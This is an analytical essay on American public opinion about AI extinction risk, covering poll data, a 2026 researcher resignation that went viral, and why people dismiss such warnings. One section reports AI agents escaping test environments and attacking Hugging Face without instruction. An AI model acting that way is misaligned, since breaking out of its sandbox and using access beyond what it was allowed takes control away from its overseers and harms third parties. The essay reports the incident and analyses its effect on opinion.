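The best evidence of change over time comes from a broader question. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from late June, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points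 of that since. The survey came before the September warnings and doesn't mention extinction. Many of the concerned respondents were probably thinking about work, since 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

Between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI could end humanity grew a good deal among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

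Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but fewer want it to stop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public preferred slowing development to stopping it.

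The choice of answers also affects these results. Politico's pollster offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% said companies should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of the people who chose Politico's pause would presumably have settled for a slowdown. Campaigners who cite the 48% as support for MIRI's worldwide halt are therefore claiming too much, but politicians would make a larger mistake if they ignored the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who favoured slowing or stopping.

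Concern about human survival can be about people misusing AI, not only about a machine with its own goals. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own.

### Belief without priority

The Argument's pollsters also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name it. For every 100 voters, those figures imply roughly the following:

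| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not a top-two issue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Does not say extinction is likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Of the 27 voters who thought extinction likely, about 2 (7%) made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of the other 73. Because of rounding, the 2 could be closer to 1 or 3, so the difference between 7% and 5% means very little. As far as this poll can show, voters who think AI will probably end the human race are hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Most of the few voters who did name AI did not think extinction likely, so they must have had something else in mind.

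The title of Jain's piece goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Voters could choose only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third would count as not naming it. Polling that Gizmodo reported in April 2026 used a longer list, and AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other. Even so, it would be odd for someone who thinks AI will probably end humanity to rank it only third, and there are several possible explanations.

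One explanation is that the 6% figure is accurate but the 27% is inflated, because many of the people it counts don't really hold the belief. People asked about something they have never considered tend to answer anyway, and Rethink Priorities warned that polls on AI risk could be collecting "pseudo-opinions" of this kind. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 40% said they didn't understand the issues around AI very much or at all.

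There is some evidence that people don't make up their answers on the spot. In *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 worries about AI on a scale from 0 to 4. A random half read a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The one for superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. The longer descriptions should have changed answers made up on the spot, but they raised average concern by only 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. However, three-quarters of the participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. The average also includes worries such as deepfakes and plagiarism, about which people could have firmer opinions than they do about extinction.

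Jain instead prefers the explanation that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Other surveys fit this explanation well. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The pattern holds even for jobs, where the threat is much easier to picture. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 62% expected AI to destroy more American jobs than it created, but only 22% of people in work were very or fairly worried about their current job.

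This way of thinking is harder to defend for extinction, which would spare nobody, than for job losses, which may affect other people but not you. The belief makes sense only if the danger is far off, and the 2023 results suggest that many people thought it was. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the harm becomes visible, and compares AI to abortion. Polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The comparison works for unemployment, but it would apply to extinction only if a smaller disaster came first and left voters able to react.

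People may also feel that there is nothing they can do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and a voter who sees no difference between the parties on an issue gains little by voting on it. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57% said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79% worried that the government had no plan for the loss of whole industries. Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that people may dwell more on job loss than on extinction because they can do something about their jobs. None of this shows that powerlessness is the cause, however. Distrust can just as easily make an issue a higher priority, as it often does with corruption. To find out, a pollster would have to ask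 people who think extinction is likely whether they believe anything could prevent it.

The simplest explanation is that other problems feel more urgent. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents in Gizmodo's report said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. Blue Rose Research argues that voters see the cost of living and AI as a single threat. If so, some people who fear that AI will take their income may tell pollsters that their top issue is prices, and a ranking of issues would understate how much AI matters to them. This could explain why worries about jobs are missing from such rankings, but it would hardly explain why worries about extinction are missing, since extinction is not a cost-of-living problem.

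Extinction isn't near the top of people's worries about AI. Superintelligence came 13th of the 16 in the Clearer Thinking study, while misinformation, scams and authoritarian surveillance were the top three. Ratings in the middle of the list were close, so the exact rank means little, but the top three were clearly ahead of superintelligence. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 63% of voters in a Fox News poll thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

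Of these explanations, the sense of remoteness has the most direct support, because the same people gave different answers about society and about themselves. It is also compatible with the others. Three of the explanations would apply at once to a parent who thinks AI might end the world in 60 years, has no idea what to do about it and can't pay this month's rent.

### Who worries more

Young adults are the most likely to connect AI with extinction. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 21% of people under 30 included it among the most likely causes of human extinction, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life, however, the oldest group was the most uneasy, with 59% more concerned than excited, followed by 55% of people under 30, 51% of those aged 30 to 49 and 47% of those aged 50 to 64. Views have changed the most among people under 30. In 2021 only 31%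 of them were more concerned than excited, and since then the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25% to 11%. In 2026 polling by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

Women like AI less than men do, but they are about as likely to name it as a cause of extinction. In the same YouGov survey, 34% of men and 16% of women felt positive about AI, while 16% of men and 17% of women picked it from the list of threats. The Clearer Thinking study found women slightly more concerned on average across its 16 worries.

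People who don't use AI are more pessimistic about it. In March 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen others use it but had never used it themselves, the figure was 62%. Using a chatbot may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, and a single poll can't show which. Some of the difference may also reflect sex, because men use AI more. In June 2025 YouGov found that 31% of men and 20% of women had used it to draft or check their writing. Even so, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that Americans were using AI more and thinking worse of it.

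Together, these traits explain very little of the difference in people's concern. In the Clearer Thinking study, 12 of them, including age, sex, education, income, religiosity, political outlook and knowledge of AI, accounted for 8% of the variance in average concern between participants. Using all 12 to guess each participant's score would typically give errors only about 4% smaller than guessing the overall average every time. Self-reported knowledge of AI made no detectable difference, although only ten people in the sample called themselves experts.

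Spirituality was the only trait noticeably linked to concern about superintelligence alone, with a correlation of 0.20 (about 4% of the variance). There was no comparable link for participants who described themselves as religious rather than spiritual. A tentative explanation in the study is that spiritual people may be more drawn to existential questions.

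## Why did one warning spread in September 2026 when earlier ones had not?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within two days his post had more than 150 million views. Better-known people had been giving similar warnings since 2023 without reaching an audience that large.

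### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a very large body of text, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, considered his most powerful line to be that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

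That line is a claim about what researchers believe, and it also repeats their claim about what AI could do. Coxon's colleagues confirmed the first claim within a day. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

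People outside Anthropic also supported the warning. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team, who wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That week, OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

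The headlines overstated how much Hubinger agreed with Coxon. The end of the decade is about 2030, but ten years from September 2026 is 2036, and someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 may think that most of the danger comes after 2030. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. His post is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold the belief, but a three-sentence post could hardly give the reasons needed to judge whether the belief is true.

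### The reactions

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development, and he invited other senators to a briefing on the technology's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg judged that no earlier warning had drawn such a quick response from both parties.

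Officials and advisers in the Trump administration were harder on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described Coxon's message as every fear about AI in one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could limit the harm. His department was in court with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, so he was not a neutral party. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic must pause its planned share offering until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims.

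It is unclear what the investigators would have looked for. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight.

Other people suspected a sales pitch. Axios reported that many took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because it came weeks before an offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He did still hold shares in OpenAI, which would also rise in price if talk of danger makes AI companies look valuable, but giving up his Anthropic shares to achieve that would be a strange way to make money. This defence doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked at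 Anthropic. However, he wrote that the company had no plan for controlling its future product, and companies don't usually publicize such a problem when they are selling shares to the public.

A more serious complaint was that Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots, or examples of executives ignoring a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle because he had revealed nothing private about either company.

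These critics are right about the charge of irresponsibility. If a company has behaved recklessly, someone should be able to point to particular decisions, and a regulator could act on them. The extinction claim is different, because no leaked email could show what a machine that doesn't exist yet will do. To support that claim, Coxon would have needed an argument like MIRI's five steps, which readers could have checked for a weak step.

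Forlini also objected that Coxon had given the public nothing to do. A friend of hers, an arts reporter, had asked their group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", and Forlini could find no answer in the post. Coxon did have some proposals, but none that an arts reporter could carry out. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reports that he thought American laboratories could now agree to pace their work, and that he raised the possibility of a temporary moratorium on more capable models. His most direct appeal was to other researchers, whom he urged to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down.

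The computer scientist Cal Newport did not believe the claim, but he was furious that Anthropic's staff believed they were building something that might kill everyone and kept building it. He suggested that Congress should step in. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that systems built on language models cannot by themselves become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence, so a poll that asked only whether AI will cause extinction would count him as unworried. But he thinks that one narrow type, which companies equip for hacking and leave running for days without supervision, is already dangerous, and that companies could stop developing it with almost no loss of revenue.

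### Three posts compared

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's audience with those of two researchers who had resigned earlier. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

| | Date | Views | What the author warned of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Sharma | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | "The world is in peril" |
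| Coxon | September 2026 | Over 150 million in two days | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |

Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, so these figures don't measure how many people read the posts to the end or believed them.

The earlier warnings were also less like Coxon's than they look, because Coxon's sentence can be understood without explanation. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it complains about a company's priorities, which outsiders could take for an office dispute. Sharma's letter was stranger. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a whole series of interconnected crises. A footnote explained these as a "poly-crisis" underpinned by a "meta-crisis", and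 cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism.

Plain wording alone can't explain the spread, though, because earlier warnings were also plainly worded. The 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence with far more famous signatories, and MIRI put "Everyone Dies" on the cover of a bestseller.

### Agreement from inside the company

When an employee resigns in protest, the company usually disagrees or keeps quiet. But when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger, a senior colleague who was staying in his job, said that Coxon was right. Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport found it more shocking than the resignation. The reply also took away the easiest way to dismiss Coxon, as a disgruntled junior who had been at Anthropic for four months.

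Yet insiders had spoken out together before, in July 2026, when employees across the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, all of them senior to Coxon. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatories, Nolan more than 1,300 and The Next Web roughly 1,400, perhaps because people kept signing. The letter made news, but it did not get a response like the one to the September warning.

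The two cases differ in tone as much as in content. Pearl joked that Coxon's key line was best read aloud by a campfire, with a torch under the chin. A request for pacing tools isn't frightening in that way. Insider support may therefore matter much more when it backs a frightening statement than when it backs a cautious one.

Hubinger's part in the spread is hard to separate from Coxon's. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the original posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Some of those people must have found the posts through Hubinger, and others would have seen them anyway. X could work out the proportions from its records of who shared which post and when.

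### The Hugging Face incident

When *Wired* asked Coxon why his warning had spread, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent cases of AI systems escaping from their test environments.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed these cases about a week apart over the summer. Each company said its models had broken out of a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Marks stressed that no one had asked the models to do this. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

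The incident gave people who had always thought of escaping AI as a film plot a real example with a named victim. Forlini considered it one of the main reasons for the post's success, and the dates support her, since Leike and Sharma had both resigned before the public knew of any such escape. The incident is also some evidence for the second and third steps of MIRI's argument, because the agents kept working towards a target in ways their developers had not wanted. It is much weaker evidence for the fourth step, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because these systems were caught and nobody died.

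But the July letter also came after the Hugging Face incident, when the news was fresher, and it did not spread in the same way. At most, the incident made a warning like Coxon's easier to believe.

*What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) reports that early on 8 September, the day of the warning, posts on X claimed that 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked together for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The first posts exaggerated the result, but it was a real breakthrough, and people who had spent the day reading about it may have been more willing to believe in superhuman machines by the evening.

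### An audience that already disliked AI

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that earlier warnings circulated within a small community and then faded. By September, he argues, the summer's incident and the advances in mathematics had made people more receptive, and Coxon set off the reaction without expecting it. Lambert has no stake in the claim's success. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

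Lichtenberg instead argues that political conditions helped the warning spread. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash to amplify his warning, but by September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby.

Opinion polls only partly support this explanation. General concern about AI has hardly moved in Pew's surveys since 2023, so the public was about as uneasy when Leike wrote as when Coxon did. Between the two warnings, however, organised opposition grew, and people came to see AI as more important compared with other issues. These changes could make people, such as those angry about their electricity bills, more likely to share a post attacking AI companies, whether or not they believed that AI would kill them.

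### Was it a campaign?

Some critics thought the spread was planned. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked at an AI company. Many in that movement regard AI as a grave threat. Goertzel thinks Coxon joined the industry to change it from within, then chose when to give his warning, with the support of an experienced network. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere, and admits that the exact grant size he cites is online gossip.

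Coxon certainly planned some of the publicity, since he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. Later in the month, the media company Pirate Wires said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had been booking his interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organisation. The Pirate Wires announcement, reposted on a conservative forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), relies on unnamed sources.

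If the report is accurate, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and they can reasonably trust him less on other points they can't check. That help would also help to explain how he appeared in so many outlets at once, but not how he reached 150 million views, because campaigners promote warnings all the time and most get far less attention. Lambert thinks Coxon probably did ask advocacy groups to amplify the post, but calls this normal practice and says nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely.

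### Chance, and how a cascade works

Large differences in reach can come from small differences in how readily people share. Suppose each round of sharing multiplies a post's audience by 1.5. If a lucky early repost or a slightly sharper sentence raises that figure to 2, the audience after 11 rounds is about 24 times as large, which is close to the gap between Leike and Coxon. Real posts don't spread this regularly, but the example shows how Coxon's warning could have reached so many more people without the public being 25 times as frightened in 2026 as in 2024.

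Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a process of this kind that acts on beliefs as well as on audiences. They called it an availability cascade. Lichtenberg, who applied the idea to Coxon, describes a chain reaction that goes roughly like this:

1. Someone voices a belief in public, for example that AI could soon kill everyone.
2. Other people repeat it, report it or argue about it.
3. Because the belief keeps turning up, it comes to mind easily, and people tend to find such a belief more plausible.
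4. More people therefore voice it, which sends the process back to the second step.

The post can keep spreading from reader to reader without anyone learning a new fact about AI. People who share it to mock it also show it to more people.

A related idea, the information cascade, explains how even careful people can copy one another. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hunch about it that is right 70% of the time. They speak in turn, and the first two say the claim is true. The third person's hunch is that it is false, but with two hunches against one, the claim still has a 70% chance of being true, so it is sensible to agree with the others. Everyone who speaks later is in the same position. A thousand people may agree, although only the first two have contributed any information.

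In this example, the first two hunches are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. So when they agree, they are wrong about one time in six. When they are wrong, the cascade that follows is wrong too, however many people join it, because its reliability depends only on the few judgements that started it.

A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, because it depends on repetition and people can repeat a true warning just as often. Asbestos would have been no less dangerous if a cascade had spread the early warnings about it. So we can't judge whether Coxon's claim is true from the fact that it spread by a cascade, or from the 150 million views.

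How much weight the public support for Coxon deserves therefore depends partly on how independent the people who spoke first were. Hubinger, Marks and Benton know far more about AI than the average user of X. But they work for the same company and have presumably read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts who had reached the conclusion separately. Lambert goes further, saying that people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. This is an outsider's impression, and insiders could answer that they have seen systems he hasn't.

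A cascade is compatible with the other explanations, because something has to start it and keep people sharing. A plain sentence, a colleague's endorsement, a real incident and a hostile public could all have done this. All four were present in the same week, so this one case can't show how much each contributed, or whether the post would have failed without one of them. Lichtenberg, Lambert and Forlini also published their explanations on 10 September, when they already knew the outcome. If the post had failed to spread, a commentator could have explained just as easily that the public was tired of predictions of doom. A fair test would need a long list of insiders' warnings, including the many that were forgotten, with the wording, date and endorsements of each.

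### After the first week

Bills were the most concrete political response. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, used the moment to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to establish oversight of advanced models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further and pause advanced development until safety rules were in place. The writer Claire Berlinski, commenting on Josh of Arc's essay, saw only "a minor social media brouhaha" and predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. Cruz's remark doesn't prove her wrong, because a senator can call something scary, or even introduce a bill, without any colleague voting for it.

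Polls for Politico and the Associated Press found that public concern was high in the weeks that followed. Neither poll shows by itself that Coxon changed anyone's mind, because that would require earlier answers to the same question. YouGov has earlier answers, but they date from 2023, and much of the growth in concern it found among liberals may have come before anyone had heard of him.

Pew is better able to measure a lasting change. Its last survey was in late June, about ten weeks before the resignation. Its results have been so steady that even a five-point rise in concern in the next survey would stand out, although the rise could not be attributed to Coxon alone, given everything else that happened between the two surveys.

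## Why do some people dismiss the claim without examining it?

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, and why. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not weight the sample to match the population. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could have more than one theme.

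| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason people gave was that AI shouldn't be ranked with pandemics and nuclear war, often because they thought climate change or some other problem was more urgent. People could object to the ranking without rejecting the extinction claim, and they could still have wanted something done about AI. Respondents below the median age gave this reason much more often (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%).

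The second reason is closer to dismissal out of hand. About 80 people wrote that AI would not cause extinction, some without saying why. But the survey asked for a brief explanation, so an answer like "that won't happen" doesn't show how much thought the person gave the question. Many who said "not yet" seemed to think that AI's current weakness settled the matter. It does only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if there will be time to react when it does.

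The table doesn't include distrust of the people making the claim, although critics in the press raised it constantly in 2026. Rethink Priorities warned that stated reasons may be rationalisations, because people often don't know why they believe what they do. Someone may also have several reasons for disagreeing, and still disagree after hearing a good answer to the one they wrote down.

### Causes people may not notice

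Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 about the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim false because it is unlike anything in one's experience. The habit takes little effort and is usually right, but it works badly when the world is changing. In 1935 most people would have laughed at the idea of one bomb destroying a city. The heuristic would explain flat denials like those in the survey, but respondents may also have given short answers because they didn't want to type more. The theory is also convenient for someone whose own claims sound absurd, because it lets them treat any ridicule as evidence of bias.

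Some people may also dismiss the claim because it sounds like a film. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* leave audiences feeling that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains rather than in a serious policy debate. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel writes in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) that watching robots try to kill everyone makes people think it more likely. Films could have both effects, on different viewers, and nobody has shown which is larger. Only about ten of the 342 people in the survey mentioned science fiction. Resemblance to fiction is also poor evidence against a claim, since H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, before any existed.

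People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, and most people guess far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including one in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias still fell for it. They argue that the bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, which would fit the "not yet" answers. But it only misleads people about AI if AI keeps growing exponentially without reaching a limit, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

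Another possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. Terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by clinging to their existing view of the world and pushing the reminder away. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "everyone dies" catches the public's attention and then drives most people off. This inference is shaky, because the studies behind it concern other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, and because Many Labs 4, a large project that repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, did not find the effect. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, confronted Americans with their own deaths and still helped to mobilise them. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that these viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and many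 remembered the Second World War, while nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover. They may well be right, but that would mean people dismiss the claim because the danger is unfamiliar, not because it reminds them of death.

Some people avoid thinking about the claim because they would feel obliged to act if they believed it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about the subject. He asks whether he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent extinction if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of it within five years. He compares this resistance to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. One person's account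 can't show how common this motive is, but few people would report it in a survey.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

The most common reason for distrust in 2026 was that the people giving the warnings sell the product. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, a machine powerful enough to kill everyone must be worth a great deal of investment. Hamiel calls this the "human extinction humble brag" and thinks the companies have to keep up with one another, because if Sam Altman says OpenAI's models could end humanity and Dario Amodei says nothing, OpenAI seems to have the better models. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying that companies use "AI" to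 mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that such a plot would be very stupid. Several insiders also put a lot of money at risk by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander's best evidence is the record of a conversation between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, in which Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he can hardly have been advertising them.

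This refutes the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell software. But Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Ball also accepts their good faith. Both critics object instead to the effects of the warnings. So does Marcus, who says that ten years of talk about doom have made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors give them billions more every time. A sincere warning can work as an advertisement, but it is harder to establish that these did, because AI products improved enormously over the same ten years, which also gave investors a reason to invest.

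### The case for dismissing it quickly

Nobody has time to examine every prediction of the end of the world. An essayist for the Social Science Research Council cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected an apocalypse. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, adds Malthus's forecast of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, and recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky's missed date is more telling than the length of the list, because only survivors can compile such a list. His mistake is a reason to trust his other forecasts less, but it gives little reason to doubt Hinton's. Shariatmadari concludes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

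The Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which Alexander first published in 2013, offers a better defence of quick dismissal. A friend had complained to him that most people lack the skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he thought, "Wait, no, that would be a terrible idea." He could out-argue most uneducated people on almost anything, true or false, and experts in strange theories of ancient history could do the same to him. He would read one of them and find the case overwhelming, then read a rebuttal and find that overwhelming too. If false arguments in a field convince you as often as true ones, being convinced isn't evidence that an argument is true, and you do better to keep your earlier beliefs. Alexander limits this to fields he knows little about, and for most people machine learning is such a field.

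The programmer Maciej Cegłowski applied a similar thought to AI in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016). He opens with a doomsday claim that deserved attention, the 1945 question of whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists could answer it by calculating whether the reaction would sustain itself. No such calculation is available for superintelligence, yet if the future of trillions of beings is at stake, Cegłowski says in a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), "it's not rational to work on any other problem", including malaria and war. He thinks this appeals especially to clever people, who follow an argument wherever it leads. By his reasoning, a sensible person can dismiss a robed stranger's proof that the world is ending without finding the error in it.

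Both defences can lead people to dismiss a true warning. Most listeners couldn't check the argument of those who first warned about asbestos either, and a public that had adopted Alexander's policy would have kept breathing the dust until the experts agreed. The policy also requires an expert consensus for laypeople to follow, and experts disagree about AI.

### What an insider's word is worth

Someone who never reads the argument can still consider who believes it. Suppose one in 1,000 claims of this kind is true, and well-informed insiders endorse half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones. Their endorsement is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

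Out of 100,000 such claims, 100 are true, and insiders endorse 50 of them. Insiders also endorse 9,990 of the 99,900 false claims. So of the 10,040 endorsed claims a listener might hear, 50 are true, or about 0.5%. An insider's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by five, from 1:999 to 5:999.

A listener can therefore accept that insiders are well informed and that their testimony is evidence, and still think the claim is almost certainly false. Two more endorsements of the same strength would raise the probability that it is true to about 11%, but only if the endorsements were independent, and those of three colleagues at Anthropic are not.

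The result depends mostly on the starting figure. The same single endorsement raises a starting figure of 1 in 20 to about 21%. That is close to the lower of two estimates by Alexander, one in five and one in three, which the psychologist Steven Pinker cites and finds far too high in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). No testimony can raise a starting figure of zero, and in another survey by Rethink Priorities, 13% of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, though some of them presumably meant "very small".

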